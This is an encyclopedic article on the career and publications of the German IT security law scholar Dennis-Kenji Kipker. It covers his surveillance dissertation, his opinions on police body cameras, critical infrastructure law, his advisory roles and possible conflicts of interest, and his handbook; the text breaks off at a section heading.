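# Dennis-Kenji Kipker: career and work in German IT security law

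## How did Kipker come to IT security law at the University of Bremen?

Dennis-Kenji Kipker is a German legal scholar who works on IT security law, data protection and technology policy. He earned his law degree and doctorate at the University of Bremen and stayed there as a researcher. He is now an honorary professor at Hochschule Bremen, the city's university of applied sciences, and scientific director of the cyberintelligence.institute, a research company in Frankfurt am Main. His first subject was what the police and the intelligence services may do with people's data, rather than the security of companies.

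### What IT security law requires

IT security law requires states, companies and manufacturers to protect computer systems and data against attack and failure. It overlaps with data protection law. For example, a hospital needs a legal ground under data protection law to hold a patient's record, and IT security law also requires it to keep the systems that store the record working during an attack.

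The national authority is the Federal Office for Information Security (BSI). It protects the federal government's networks, publishes standards and warnings, and collects reports of serious incidents. Many of those reports come from operators of critical infrastructure (KRITIS in German legal shorthand), meaning hospitals, power and water supplies, and other facilities whose failure would seriously harm the public. A federal regulation determines which facilities count, mostly by size, and the usual threshold is supplying 500,000 people.

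The IT Security Act of 2015 (IT-SiG) gave these operators three main duties. They had to secure their systems according to the "state of the art", prove to the BSI every two years that they had done so, and report significant disruptions. The Bundestag extended the act in 2021 with the IT Security Act 2.0.

EU law also governs IT security. The NIS Directive of 2016 obliged every member state to set up a cybersecurity authority and an incident response team, and to impose security and reporting duties on operators of essential services and on some digital providers, such as cloud services and online marketplaces. Its 2022 successor, NIS2, covers far more sectors, reaches most medium-sized and large companies in them, and makes management answerable for security. Because a directive takes effect through national legislation, how much it changes in a country depends largely on the laws already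 in place. Kipker's own list of publications, *Verzeichnis der Veröffentlichungen* (2022), includes a 2016 article on the first directive titled "Germany is well positioned for the new European Cybersecurity Space". Germany's IT-SiG, passed a year before the directive, already contained much of what the directive required.

### Law degree and doctorate

Kipker received a diploma in law in 2011 and a doctorate in law in 2015, both from Bremen, according to the Riga Graduate School of Law (RGSL). The speakers' agency Premium Speakers writes on its page *Dennis-Kenji Kipker* that he "studied law and computer science", but gives no university, degree or year for the computer science. RGSL does not list it, and the author's note in his published dissertation, *Informationelle Freiheit und staatliche Sicherheit* (2016), mentions only law at Bremen. He may have taken computer science courses without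 earning a degree, or studied the subject later.

Benedikt Buchner, then a law professor at Bremen, supervised Kipker's dissertation, and Marie-Theres Tinnefeld of Hochschule München was the other examiner. In November 2015 it won the doctoral prize awarded by the Bremen law faculty and the city-state's senator for justice. The dissertation, whose title translates as "Informational Freedom and State Security", examines how a state under the rule of law can use modern surveillance technology without undermining the rights of the people it watches.

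Kipker argues that freedom and security depend on each other and that each must sometimes give way, so the lawyer's task is to balance them. He uses "informational freedom" to mean the freedom that goes with using information and communication technology. The 1949 German constitution names only one protection for it, the secrecy of telecommunications, so the Federal Constitutional Court developed most of the others. In 1973, the court established the general right of personality as an independent right. In 1983, in a case about the national census, it derived the right to informational self-determination, a person's right to decide on the disclosure and use of data about them. In 2008, in a case about secret online searches, it added a right to the confidentiality and integrity of IT systems.

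His remedy is mostly procedural. Kipker argues that a computer search of a large body of data interferes with nobody's rights until it finds a match, as long as it passes nothing personal to an investigator before then. Because a loose criterion for a match turns innocent people into suspects, he wants legislation to set the thresholds, and he extends the presumption of innocence from criminal trials to police work that aims to prevent harm.

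The first step of this argument was consistent with the case law when it was written, but no longer is. In 2008 the Constitutional Court had held that an automatic number-plate check interferes with no rights if it finds no match and deletes the data at once. In December 2018 the court abandoned that view and held that such checks interfere with the rights of everyone whose plate they capture. (Kipker lists a 2019 commentary on the decisions, written with Paul Galyga.) The call for statutory thresholds still stands and is arguably stronger, since the search itself now needs a legal justification even when it finds nothing.

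Other chapters cover oversight, databases shared by police and intelligence services, and digital evidence. Kipker concludes that Germany has enough oversight controls in theory, but that some of them work poorly in practice. One example is the parliamentary panel that supervises the intelligence services, where he criticises the opposition's limited rights.

The chapter closest to his later field concerns the "state trojan", spyware that German authorities used on suspects' computers. In 2011 the Chaos Computer Club, a German hackers' association, published an analysis of one such program and exposed serious security flaws. Private firms write such software, and an authority that never sees the source code cannot check what the program does on the target machine or who else might get in through it. Kipker asks for access to the code, a security plan for the software's whole life cycle, uniform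 vetting of suppliers and more development by the state itself. Power companies face the same questions of supplier control and system integrity. Kipker's publisher lists three reviews of the book, including one by Thomas Petri, Bavaria's data protection commissioner.

### Police body cameras

Kipker applied the same way of thinking to police body cameras. In 2015 he and Hauke Gärtner published an article on the constitutional requirements for their use in the *Neue Juristische Wochenschrift* (NJW), a leading German law weekly. An opinion for the Hessian parliament followed, dated 27 August 2015, ahead of a hearing on a bill to regulate the cameras. *Schriftliche Stellungnahme* (Kipker, 2016), a thirteen-page opinion on a similar bill in Lower Saxony, set out the reasoning in detail and drew on the NJW article.

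A body camera records the image and voice of someone whose identity the officer has often just checked. Kipker regards this as a considerable interference with the right to informational self-determination. The police therefore need an express statutory power, precise enough for people to know when an officer may film them. This was under debate in several states. A paper before the Schleswig-Holstein state parliament (Landtag) cites Kipker and Gärtner and concludes that a general video clause in the state's data protection act could not serve as a legal basis for using body cameras to avert danger.

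Lower Saxony's bill allowed officers to record openly during identity checks in publicly accessible places if recording was necessary to protect officers or others from a danger to life or limb. Kipker approved of that last condition, which resembled the rule Hesse had adopted in September 2015. He thought Saarland's broader rule, which let officers film to avert any concrete danger, was constitutionally doubtful. He also wanted Lower Saxony's statute to name the body-worn camera, which appeared only in the explanatory notes.

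He derived limits from the right and the legal basis. Officers may not film a whole patrol, because they would record passers-by unconnected to any danger. They must announce the recording and wear marked vests, and a light on the camera must show when it is running. The law should set a maximum storage period, and he suggested Hamburg's four days as a guide.

His most careful argument concerns pre-recording. In this mode the camera films from the moment an officer switches it on and keeps overwriting a buffer of up to about five minutes, so that a later recording includes what led up to it. Supporters said the buffer did not interfere with anyone's rights and cited the case law on number plates. Kipker answered that the analogy fails because a camera does not run an untargeted comparison of data, and an officer, not a machine, decides what to keep.

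In practice, the camera also hardly deters anyone if the officer truthfully explains that it will erase everything unless violence threatens. But if the officer lets people believe that the recording is permanent, the police breach their duty of transparency.

The cameras' calming effect was less certain than the legislators assumed. They relied on a pilot that began in Frankfurt's Alt-Sachsenhausen district in May 2013, which the police had judged a success. Kipker pointed out that the police had at times doubled the size of the video teams during the pilot. Fewer attacks might therefore reflect the extra officers and not the cameras, which is a serious weakness in the evidence. His opinion treats the benefit as an assumption and concludes that if the cameras do de-escalate, no milder means would work equally well.

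He also wanted body cameras to benefit the people they film. The recording should show the officers' conduct as well as the citizen's. An independent trustee body should store the footage, and officers should hand out a card explaining where it is and how to see it. People should be able to demand that an officer switch the camera on, a right Bremen had already written into its police act in 2016. In an opinion for the Thuringian parliament, Arzt (2021) observed that the debate had moved in this direction, with newer laws in Bremen and Berlin giving those affected some rights, but he still considered the Thuringian proposal constitutionally problematic. There has also been pressure to expand police powers. The Hessischer Landtag (2024) took expert opinions on a bill to allow body cameras inside homes, whereas Lower Saxony's bill had confined them to public places.

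### From the institute to critical infrastructure

Kipker did this work at the Institute for Information, Health and Medical Law (IGMR), where he had been a research associate since 2011. University of Bremen's *Institute for Information, Health and Medical Law* dates the institute to 1998 and describes its field as the regulation of health and information law, in scholarship, practice and policy. RGSL gives his later position as "Research Managing Director". He is now an associated member of the institute, and the law faculty's page, University of Bremen's *Prof. Dr. Dennis-Kenji Kipker*, lists him as an external lecturer.

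Kipker started in health law, which proved useful for his work on IT security. His early articles deal with patient data and medical confidentiality. A hospital that must keep records confidential may also be critical infrastructure, and a 2017 book chapter treats the health sector as such.

Kipker turned to IT security law in 2015, when he became the IGMR staff member responsible for the project "Networked IT Security for Critical Infrastructures" (VeSiKi). The Bundestag passed the IT-SiG that summer. The Federal Ministry of Education and Research funded VeSiKi as accompanying research, which meant that it connected other funded projects on the IT security of critical infrastructure and collected their results. Kipker's listed work from the project includes its research agenda, written with eleven co-authors, a November 2015 working paper on the new act, a workshop in Augsburg for the funded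 projects, and later contributions to a volume of case studies. He also lists a legal assessment of a training game that teaches employees to resist social engineering, the manipulation of people into giving up access or information.

VeSiKi also produced the IT-Security Navigator, which linked operators' legal duties under the IT-SiG to the technical standards that help to fulfil them. The act requires operators to follow the state of the art but does not specify what that means for a particular waterworks or clinic. Many technical standards contain such detail, but they come from standards bodies and are not themselves law. Kipker and Sophia Harth had presented a forerunner in 2016 as an "IT security landscape" for small and medium-sized companies, which rarely employ a lawyer for such matters. From 2017 he described the Navigator in several articles with Andreas Harner and Sven Müller.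 Because these articles were written by people involved in the work, they are good evidence of the Navigator's purpose but weak evidence of how many operators used it.

Kipker was now helping companies find out what the law required of them, whereas his dissertation was about the limits on what authorities may do. His work also came to involve engineering regularly, and RGSL also lists him as legal adviser to the VDE, the German association for electrical, electronic and information technology.

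The North-German Research School for Information Security, Computer Forensics and Privacy (NorShiP), which Kipker coordinated from the IGMR, launched in November 2019 with the same mix of disciplines. The University of Bremen said it would pool the region's expertise. Two of the university's computing groups joined, along with Hochschule Bremen, the German Aerospace Center's institute for protecting maritime infrastructure in Bremerhaven, and the regional office of the VDE. Bremen's senator for science, Claudia Schilling, became patron. The programme was meant to bring law and computer science students together on visits to IT companies and at an annual summer school. At the launch, Kipker described his ambition for a "cybersecurity and data protection lighthouse" in the north.

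Kipker's publication list has no titles on IT security before 2015. His earlier articles cover patient data, social networks, official requests for user data, and PRISM, the American surveillance programme that Edward Snowden revealed. In 2016 he published on both his earlier interests and IT security, with pieces on the state trojan as well as the IT-SiG, the NIS Directive and the regulation defining critical infrastructure. By 2019 he was writing about the duty of manufacturers and sellers to supply security updates, and about the drafts of the IT Security Act 2.0. A legal handbook on cybersecurity followed in 2020, and by 2022 he had also written about payment services and railways.

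Kipker was still writing about surveillance in 2022, including about EncroChat, the encrypted phone network that European police infiltrated, and about a constitutional complaint against Hesse's rules for secret access to computers.

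## What posts has Kipker held since 2021, in Bremen, Frankfurt and on boards?

Kipker has been honorary professor for IT security law at Hochschule Bremen (HSB) since 1 October 2021. This is his main academic title, but it is unsalaried. He has since become director of a research company in Frankfurt, joined an advisory board on digital health care, and taken roles at several private firms. Some of those firms sell products in fields he comments on publicly.

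### The honorary professorship

According to the University of Bremen's *Dr. Dennis-Kenji Kipker new Honorary Professor at the HSB*, he was to teach in HSB's Faculty of Electrical Engineering and Informatics and at its Professional School. He would teach foundation courses and specialised topics between law and technology, such as "cybersecurity and law" and "technology and information regulation". His students would therefore largely be engineers and computer scientists, which suited his years of work matching legal duties to technical standards.

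The *Bremisches Hochschulgesetz*, the State of Bremen's higher education act, defines the position of honorary professor. In the version in force from March 2016 to June 2017, a university's rectorate could appoint people whose scholarship met the standard for a professorship, or whose professional practice was outstanding. A faculty had to propose them, and the rectorate had to assess them and give reasons for its decision. The appointment created no employment relationship. The rectorate normally set the amount of teaching, examining or research at the outset, and it could withdraw the appointment from someone under 65 who neglected those duties without good reason. Honorary professors could not become rector or dean, and they received a full professor's membership rights only in exceptional cases.

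Bremen's senator for science normally appoints regular professors on the rectorate's proposal, as the extracts in HfÖV Bremen's *Bremisches Hochschulgesetz (BremHG)* (2024) show. These professors are civil servants or employees, and the senator can set their teaching load by regulation. They also have to teach their subject across all degree programmes, under a section of the act reproduced by the HRK, the association of German universities. They report outside work through the dean, who should comment on whether it interferes with their duties. An honorary professor has no employment relationship with the university, so this reporting rule would not normally cover Kipker's work elsewhere.

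Later documents omit the word "honorary". Kipker (2023) wrote *Schriftliche Stellungnahme „Cybersicherheit“* to the Bundestag in January 2023 on Hochschule Bremen letterhead, using the title "Professor für IT-Sicherheitsrecht". He has the same title on the title page of his legal handbook, *Cybersecurity*, and on the Hochschule's staff page, which also lists an office and a telephone number. This could suggest that a regular chair followed the honorary professorship.

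Kipker's honorary professorship at HSB almost certainly did not become a regular chair. German honorary professors commonly call themselves "professor", and having an office does not make someone an employee. His London Speaker Bureau biography, which mentions an award from 2025, still describes him as an honorary professor at HSB since 2021, and he would have little reason to advertise the lesser title if he held a regular chair. The biography also indicates that his link with HSB continued into 2025 or beyond, although some of his other recent biographies omit HSB.

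Myra Security's *Dennis-Kenji Kipker joins the Myra Advisory Board* (2024) wrongly describes him as professor of IT security law at the University of Bremen. The university itself places the professorship at HSB.

### The cyberintelligence.institute

Kipker was also research director of the cyberintelligence.institute (CII) in Frankfurt am Main by 24 July 2024, according to Myra's announcement of that date. Other biographies translate the title as "scientific director". According to the London Speaker Bureau and his own website, he founded the institute.

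The institute is a GmbH, a German limited company, according to the speaker profile at diruj, an institute for in-house lawyers. None of these biographies gives a founding date or names a co-founder, owner or funder. German law requires a GmbH to enter its managing directors in the public commercial register, submit a list of shareholders and file annual accounts, so anyone can check who owns the CII. The register would not show who pays for a particular study.

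In its mission text on *cyberintelligence.institute*, a page on the industrial connected-device platform IoT Use Case, the CII positions itself between industry and science, NGOs and start-ups. It describes cooperation and the exchange of knowledge across disciplines and countries as its core idea, and commits itself to advocating greater digital security. The text lists no studies, staff or projects, so it is evidence of the institute's aims but not its output. Kipker's biographies list the research fields as cybersecurity, corporate strategy and digital resilience in global crises, with a focus on Chinese and US IT law.

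At the IGMR, Kipker had worked at a public university, on research whose funder was publicly known. A private company can choose its own subjects and clients and does not have to disclose who commissions its work. The change also brought research and consulting closer together. The London Speaker Bureau writes that, as the CII's director, he advises the German government, the European Commission and companies around the world.

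In Bremen, he kept the honorary professorship, the external lectureship at the university's law faculty and his associate membership of the IGMR. None of these is a full-time post.

### Advisory, teaching and company roles

Kipker's biographies list many other roles, but several of them share text. His profiles at diruj and at KuppingerCole, an analyst firm, contain an identical paragraph, including the claim that he is "one of the leading minds in cyber security". The Chaos Computer Club's speaker profile for its 2024 congress has several of the same sentences. A role that appears only in these three profiles therefore effectively has one source, probably Kipker himself.

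The law firm reuschlaw lists Kipker as "Of Counsel", a title for a lawyer or expert who works with a firm without being a partner. Riga Graduate School of Law's *Viesprofesori un vieslektori* lists him as a visiting professor of European and international data protection and IT security law. Nord Security's *Online privacy and security on a global scale* lists him as one of the company's three advisers. Hochschule Bremen announced his appointment to the Digital Advisory Board of gematik, the company responsible for German health care's digital network.

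In the table, "self-description" marks a role that no page from the organisation itself confirms. A dash means the source gives no start date.

| Type | Organisation and role | Start | Source | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public body | gematik: member of the Digital Advisory Board | 2024 | Hochschule Bremen | Announced by HSB |
| Public body | BSI: member of the cybersecurity expert group for the space sector | – | diruj | Self-description |
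| Association | VDE: legal adviser, including to its security team CERT@VDE | – | reuschlaw, Kipker | Self-description |
| Association | European Academy for Freedom of Information and Data Protection (EAID), Berlin: board member | – | reuschlaw | Self-description |
| Association | German Informatics Society: head of the presidium's "Digitization" working group | – | reuschlaw | Self-description |
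| Association | World Justice Project, US: volunteer | – | Chaos Computer Club | Self-description |
| University | Hochschule Bremen: honorary professor | October 2021 | University of Bremen | Confirmed |
| University | University of Bremen: external lecturer | – | University of Bremen | Confirmed |
| University | Riga Graduate School of Law: visiting professor | – | Riga Graduate School of Law | Confirmed |
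| University | African Center for Cyberlaw & Cybercrime Prevention, Nelson Mandela University: advisory board member | – | Chaos Computer Club | Self-description |
| Company | CII: scientific director and founder | By July 2024 | Myra Security, London Speaker Bureau | Self-description |
| Company | reuschlaw: Of Counsel | – | reuschlaw | Confirmed |
| Company | Certavo, Bremen: executive director | – | Riga Graduate School of Law | Self-description |
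| Company | Myra Security: advisory board member | July 2024 | Myra Security | Confirmed |
| Company | Nord Security: adviser | – | Nord Security | Confirmed |

Some of these entries may be out of date. The Riga profile that lists Certavo, a compliance management company, still gives Kipker's post as research managing director of the IGMR, and its listed publications date from 2017 and 2018, so he may have left Certavo since then. The EAID seat is in the same profile, but it also appears on reuschlaw's page, which lists books from 2023.

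Nearly every biography also calls Kipker an adviser to the German government and the European Commission, but none names a ministry, a contract or a period. His advice to parliament is better documented. In a 32-page opinion from 2023, he answered questions from the Bundestag's digital committee for a hearing on who is responsible for cybersecurity in Germany.

The London Speaker Bureau writes that he sits on companies' supervisory boards, but doesn't name any. That is a stronger claim, because a German supervisory board oversees the management and has legal duties, while an advisory board usually has only the tasks the company gives it. Myra and Nord Security both describe him as an adviser.

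### What gematik's board can decide

gematik develops the rules and technical standards for the telematics infrastructure, the network that connects doctors' practices, hospitals, pharmacies and health insurers. Its shareholders decided on 12 June 2024 to set up the Digital Advisory Board and chose its members, according to BAG SELBSTHILFE (2024), an umbrella organisation for self-help groups of disabled and chronically ill people, which also has a seat.

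The board's tasks, as listed in HSB's announcement, are all advisory. It assesses gematik's development plans, advises the company and makes recommendations, which gematik takes into account. BAG SELBSTHILFE describes the tasks in the same words, and neither text mentions a veto or a binding vote. HSB therefore overstates the board's power by describing it as the highest body in Germany that "co-decides" on the digitalisation of the health insurers, a claim that Kipker's biographies repeat in English.

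The board could still have considerable influence. Its members include representatives of the BSI, the federal data protection commissioner, patients and researchers, as well as experts in medicine and ethics. Their subjects include the balance between data protection and security, and the use of medical data for care and research. Kipker was a natural choice because he has written about patient data since the start of his career. He welcomed the board as a chance to shape developments instead of only reacting to them, and argued that users would not trust digital health services without cybersecurity and data protection.

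gematik also has a separate general advisory board, the Beirat, whose powers gematik's *Geschäftsordnung des Beirats* (2026) sets out. That board cannot give instructions either. The rules do not apply to the Digital Advisory Board, but they show that gematik can give a body a formal role and voting rules without handing it control of the company.

### Independence

Myra Security sells cybersecurity services to operators of critical infrastructure. When Kipker joined its advisory board, co-founder Paul Kaffsack singled out his knowledge of European IT law and digital sovereignty, and said his support would strengthen the company's position in Europe. Kipker publicly argues that Europe should rely less on US suppliers. If hospitals, banks and public authorities took that advice, European providers such as Myra could gain customers.

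Nord Security has a similar interest in the law on encryption. Its best-known product, according to the World Economic Forum's *Nord Security*, is NordVPN, a virtual private network that encrypts a user's internet traffic and routes it through the provider's servers. Kipker's projects at reuschlaw include a constitutional assessment of encryption as a security measure. When NordVPN first announced an advisory team, it said the advisers would advise on its "security and commercial practices", according to Android Central's *NordVPN unveils advisory team to improve security and privacy*. This describes the team in general, not Kipker's own work for the company.

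Law firms also gain from new regulation. Kipker's work at reuschlaw includes preparing international companies for new EU cybersecurity rules, and he explains the same rules in public. It is common for German legal scholars to write paid opinions or work with law firms, but his role gives him a professional interest in the demand for such advice.

Kipker's main company roles are public. Myra, Nord Security and reuschlaw all publish them, and his diruj and KuppingerCole biographies name NordVPN. Neither biography mentions Myra, and nor does his London Speaker Bureau biography. The latter lists ZDF, *Tagesspiegel*, *Focus online* and *WirtschaftsWoche* among the outlets he writes for. Someone who knows Kipker only from that biography could not tell whether one of his columns concerned the business of a company he advises.

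Myra and Nord Security do not say whether they pay him, whether he holds shares or how they handle conflicts of interest, and their pages include no comment from him on these matters. In Myra's announcement, he says he joined because he wants to help strengthen the digital resilience of organisations in highly regulated industries.

There is no evidence that any of these firms has influenced what he says. His concern about dependence on private software suppliers goes back to his dissertation, nine years before he joined Myra's board, which suggests that it did not come from Myra. He should still mention his connection to Myra when he recommends European security providers, and to Nord Security when he writes about VPNs or encryption, so that readers can take it into account.

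## What are Kipker's main publications, and what do they contribute?

Kipker's largest publication is *Cybersecurity: Rechtshandbuch*, a legal handbook that he edits for the Munich publisher C.H. Beck. He also edits a journal and a commentary on information security law, and he has written many articles, often short notes on new bills. He has often written about the IT Security Act 2.0, security updates and Chinese law.

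### The handbook

The first edition of Kipker's book appeared in April 2020, with 597 pages and 19 other contributors. C.H. Beck advertised it as the first single volume to cover all of cybersecurity law together with the matching technical requirements. The technical part of that claim is fair, because Kipker put chapters on cryptography, networks and types of attack (chapter 2) and on the "state of the art" (chapter 3) before those on individual branches of law.

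Most of the 17 chapters then follow fields a company's lawyer already knows, such as data protection, contracts, liability and employment. Critical infrastructure comes only in chapter 12. This order makes sense because most companies don't run critical infrastructure and their security duties come from general law. Chapter 4, for example, covers a managing director's duty of care and the rules on bookkeeping.

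The second edition (2023) has 23 chapters, 49 contributors besides Kipker and more than 1,100 pages. Six new chapters account for about three quarters of the growth.

| New chapter | What it covers | Pages (approx.) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | Constitutional foundations | 20 |
| 5 | Technical standards and certification, by industry | 90 |
| 15 | Authorities at federal, state and local level, including the BSI | 80 |
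| 16 | Health and social care, including the telematics infrastructure | 100 |
| 20 | New technologies and consumer protection, including AI, security updates and disinformation | 80 |
| 23 | Typical attacks and practical defences | 30 |

The section on foreign and EU law also grew from four legal systems to eight, adding Japan, Israel, South Korea and India to the EU, the United States, China and Russia.

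In his preface, dated December 2022, Kipker argues that technological dependence across borders is growing and that states are passing laws to reduce it. He sees growing distrust of foreign states and private companies in these laws. A company that buys hardware abroad has to consider whether it can get the parts at all, whether they contain vulnerabilities and which foreign laws apply to them. Kipker thinks keeping processes in-house or within the EU can be a strategic advantage, even without an immediate economic benefit. He doesn't estimate what that would cost, although the case for it depends heavily on the cost.

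The rest of the book is mostly other people's work. Both title pages name Kipker as an author as well as the editor, but neither table of contents assigns chapters to authors. German lawyers cite such books by editor and author together, which can mislead outsiders. For example, in *Cybersecurity als Unternehmensleitungsaufgabe*, a conference volume from Bittner, Guntermann and colleagues (2021), the IT law scholar Gerald Spindler cites "Kipker/Lapp" on protection against malware. Thomas Lapp, not Kipker, wrote that chapter. Spindler argues that such protection is now a matter of course, so a company without it may share the blame for its own losses. The second edition's model citation credits the constitutional chapter to Jost-Benjamin Schrooten.

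Beckmann reviewed the handbook in the journal *Computer und Recht* (*Kipker, Cybersecurity Rechtshandbuch*, 2023). In 2021, Kipker reviewed a rival handbook on IT security law by Gerrit Hornung and Martin Schallbruch. The bookseller Schweitzer Online reproduces an extract in which he recommends it to both experienced practitioners and newcomers. He signed as managing director of Certavo, so he still held that post in 2021.

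Citation counts are a poor guide to the handbook's importance because international databases cover German legal literature patchily. Spindler's footnote at least shows that specialists were using it within about a year of publication.

### The commentary and the journal

Kipker edited *Recht der Informationssicherheit* ("Information Security Law"), a commentary published by C.H. Beck, with Philipp Reusch and Steve Ritter. His own list dates it to 2022. A commentary explains a statute section by section, which helps in disputes over the meaning of a single clause. Reusch founded reuschlaw, the firm where Kipker is Of Counsel, and Ritter also contributed to the handbook's second edition.

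Springer has published the *International Cybersecurity Law Review* since 2020. Its *Editors* page lists Kipker as editor-in-chief and Julia Utzerath, of the law firm Freshfields, as general editor. Many of the other editors are practising lawyers in cities including Munich, Tokyo, Delhi and Beijing. Utzerath and at least three of the others also wrote for the handbook's second edition, so the two projects draw on the same network. Spindler, who is outside that network, cites a 2021 article from the journal by Bou Sleiman and Gerdemann on phishing during the pandemic.

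Since 2020 Kipker has also been an editor of two German journals, *Multimedia und Recht* (MMR) and *Recht Digital* (RDi), and he has published in both. German legal scholars commonly publish in journals they edit, but his later articles in these two are weaker evidence of outside approval than articles elsewhere.

### The IT Security Act 2.0

Kipker followed this act from the first ministry draft in spring 2019 until the Bundestag passed it two years later. His first long article on it, written with Dario Scholz for MMR in 2019, has a neutral title about "new framework conditions". His later titles were more critical. He titled his note on the May 2020 draft "little new, little surprising", and *Das IT-Sicherheitsgesetz 2.0* (Kipker and Scholz, 2021), published in the data protection journal DuD, is subtitled "a critical analysis". When the Bundestag passed the act, he called it "more shadow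 than light". An English article with a similar title focuses on the BSI's additional duties and powers.

The Bundestag adopted the act on 23 April 2021 and the Bundesrat, the chamber of the federal states, endorsed it on 7 May, according to Hogan Lovells' *German Bundestag adopts IT Security Act 2.0* (2021). The act allowed the BSI to scan certain systems from outside for known vulnerabilities and to order large telecoms providers to act against specific threats. Operators of critical infrastructure had to install systems that detect attacks. The interior ministry could ban critical components from manufacturers it considered untrustworthy, a power aimed mainly at Chinese suppliers of mobile network equipment. The maximum fine rose from €100,000 to €20 million.

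According to Heuking's *German Cyber Security Act 2.0* (2021), the government justified the bill by the growing importance of cybersecurity as digitisation reaches all areas of life. A more specific reason was that the 2015 act had covered only critical infrastructure, so a large arms manufacturer could fall outside it. The new act created a category of "companies in the special public interest" with their own security duties, and added municipal waste disposal to the critical sectors.

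Experts at the Bundestag hearing on 1 March 2021 nevertheless criticised the bill, some of them harshly. Schallbruch, co-editor of the rival handbook, was one of the milder critics. In *Stellungnahme zu der Anhörung Vorlagen zur IT-Sicherheit* (2021), he thought the bill developed the law sensibly in principle, given how badly the threat had worsened. He, too, singled out its reliance on wider powers for the BSI.

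The BSI's independence matters more as those powers let it learn about more weaknesses in other people's systems. The agency belongs to the interior ministry, which is also responsible for the federal police and domestic intelligence. The BSI tries to close vulnerabilities, but investigators need some of them to stay open so they can use spyware, which is the subject of a chapter in Kipker's dissertation.

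The Bundestag's *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Umsetzung der NIS-2-Richtlinie* (2025), the bill that implemented NIS2, has since rewritten the BSI Act. It requires the BSI to base its work on scientific and technical findings, and leaves the decision on which components are critical to a government regulation. The first change offers some protection against political direction, but the BSI remains under the ministry. Kipker's handbook and commentary explain the older version of the act, so anyone checking a company's current duties needs a newer book as well.

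### Who owes a security update?

In DuD in 2019, Kipker and Michael Walkusz wrote about the duties of makers and sellers when a researcher finds a security flaw in a product's software after the sale, for example in a smart television bought a year earlier. The shop has the contract with the buyer, but only the maker can repair the software. They returned to the subject in RDi in 2021, and Kipker also presented it at the BSI's congress that year, according to the *Tagungsband zum 17. Deutschen IT-Sicherheitskongress*.

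Under German sales law in 2019, the shop was liable only for defects the television had at delivery. If the faulty code was already in it, the buyer could argue that this was a hidden defect and demand a repair, normally within two years. But if the television was secure by the standards of the time and only a new method of attack made it unsafe, it had no defect at delivery and the shop owed nothing.

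The buyer had no contract with the maker and so had to rely on tort law. Under tort law, a manufacturer must monitor its products once they are on the market and protect people from dangers to health and property, but it does not necessarily have to repair them. In 2008 the Federal Court of Justice rejected a claim that the maker of unsafe nursing beds should pay for refitting them, because a warning can be enough to avert the danger. Tort law therefore gave buyers some protection against harm but no general right to a patch.

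Two EU directives of 20 May 2019, one on digital content and one on the sale of goods, changed the shop's legal position. Until then, according to reuschlaw's *Update requirement for goods with digital content*, EU law had not clearly settled whether sellers must provide updates. Germany implemented the directives in its Civil Code, effective January 2022. A business that sells to a consumer must now provide the updates, including security updates, needed to keep the product in conformity with the contract.

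For a one-off purchase, the duty to provide updates lasts as long as the consumer can reasonably expect. For a continuous service, it lasts at least as long as the contract. A seller who has provided the update and properly informed the consumer about it is not liable if the consumer fails to install it.

In the example, it no longer matters whether the security hole existed on the day of delivery. The shop owes the update but cannot write it, so it has to get it from the maker. If that fails, the shop can seek compensation up the supply chain. The German legislature chose not to give consumers a direct claim against the maker.

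The title of Kipker and Walkusz's 2021 article asks whether the digital content directive is a gain for consumers' IT security. The directive improves their legal position, since buyers now have a claim where they often had none. But a small shop has little influence over a television manufacturer on another continent, and the phrase "reasonably expect" does not specify how long the duty lasts. Business customers do not benefit from these rules.

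A 2022 petition to the Bundestag called for a simpler solution, which would require manufacturers rather than sellers to supply free security updates for at least five years from a model's launch and at least two years from a device's first sale. The Bundestag closed the case in December 2022, reasoning that the law already partly met the request.

EU law has since moved towards the petitioner's solution. The Cyber Resilience Act of 2024 requires manufacturers to deal with vulnerabilities throughout a support period, normally at least five years, and its main duties are due to apply from December 2027. Kipker was already writing about the planned act in 2022. Coverage of the subject in his handbook grew from about one page on the digital content directive in the first edition to some 17 pages on security updates under the two directives in the second.

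### Chinese law and artificial intelligence

Kipker commented on the draft of China's Cybersecurity Law in 2015, a year before its adoption. He has since written about the rules in Russia, India, Japan, Israel and Turkey. In 2020 Wolters Kluwer published his book of guidelines on the EU's data protection regulation and the Chinese law. The same year he published an introduction to Chinese data protection law with Lu Han and Jihong Chen, a partner at a Chinese law firm and an editor of Kipker's journal.

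His chapter in the volume from Bittner and colleagues is based on a talk he gave in Hamburg in October 2020 and explains three Chinese laws to German companies. The Cybersecurity Law, in force since June 2017, combines IT security with data protection and has the state monitor networks and issue early warnings. The Cryptography Law of 2019 reserves two classes of encryption for state secrets, and a third, "commercial" class covers everything else. The Data Security Law, then a draft, sorts data into protection classes by their importance to the economy, society and national security.

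Kipker's main complaint is legal uncertainty. The laws use broad general clauses, and much of the detail comes from lower-level rules and technical standards that were still unfinished. Several authorities share responsibility, and even the right official may not give a company a binding answer. He therefore advises companies to rely on best practice, especially the experience of medium-sized German firms that have dealt with Chinese authorities for years, and suggests a national network for sharing that experience. The advice is sensible, but a firm that follows it learns what officials have tolerated so far, which may not be what the law allows.

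In the chapter, Kipker also looks for rules on AI, but the evidence is thin. None of the three laws addressed AI directly, so he points to provisions that could cover it. He calls the early-warning system in the draft Data Security Law a classic gateway for AI in IT security. But a duty to monitor risks applies whatever tool is used, so this shows only that the law permits AI.

Kipker usefully distinguishes between two kinds of AI risk. China's 2017 AI plan dealt with "safety", which he explains as protecting people from an AI system that goes wrong, but paid less attention to "security", which means protecting the system from attackers. He adds that AI can both strengthen and endanger IT security, and that Chinese law hardly reflected this.

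He expected China to adopt more specific rules within a few years, and it did, with rules on recommendation algorithms in 2022 and on generative AI in 2023. The Cybersecurity Law has also contained a provision on AI since January 2026. He also predicted that China would not become a global model for AI legislation, because its laws were too vague, and he saw an opportunity for the EU to set clear and uniform rules. His argument about vagueness has weakened as China's rules have become more detailed.

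Kipker's other early work on AI also starts from data security. In 2020 he and Sven Müller wrote a conference paper on AI in data security and a chapter for a legal handbook on AI and machine learning. The chapter covers "technical and organisational measures", the term in EU data protection law for safeguards such as encryption and access controls. In 2021 he published a comparison of IT security law in different countries in a volume on AI and smart robotics.

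## What has Kipker argued in public about cybersecurity, digital sovereignty and AI?

Kipker bases much of his public argument on a definition of cybersecurity he gave the Bundestag's digital committee in January 2023. He wrote that cybersecurity is the technical and organisational work that keeps IT systems running without errors, and that the state should keep this work separate from its other aims. He has since commented on NIS2, Microsoft's role in German public offices and AI, though the definition fits some of these subjects better than others.

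### Who should be responsible for cybersecurity

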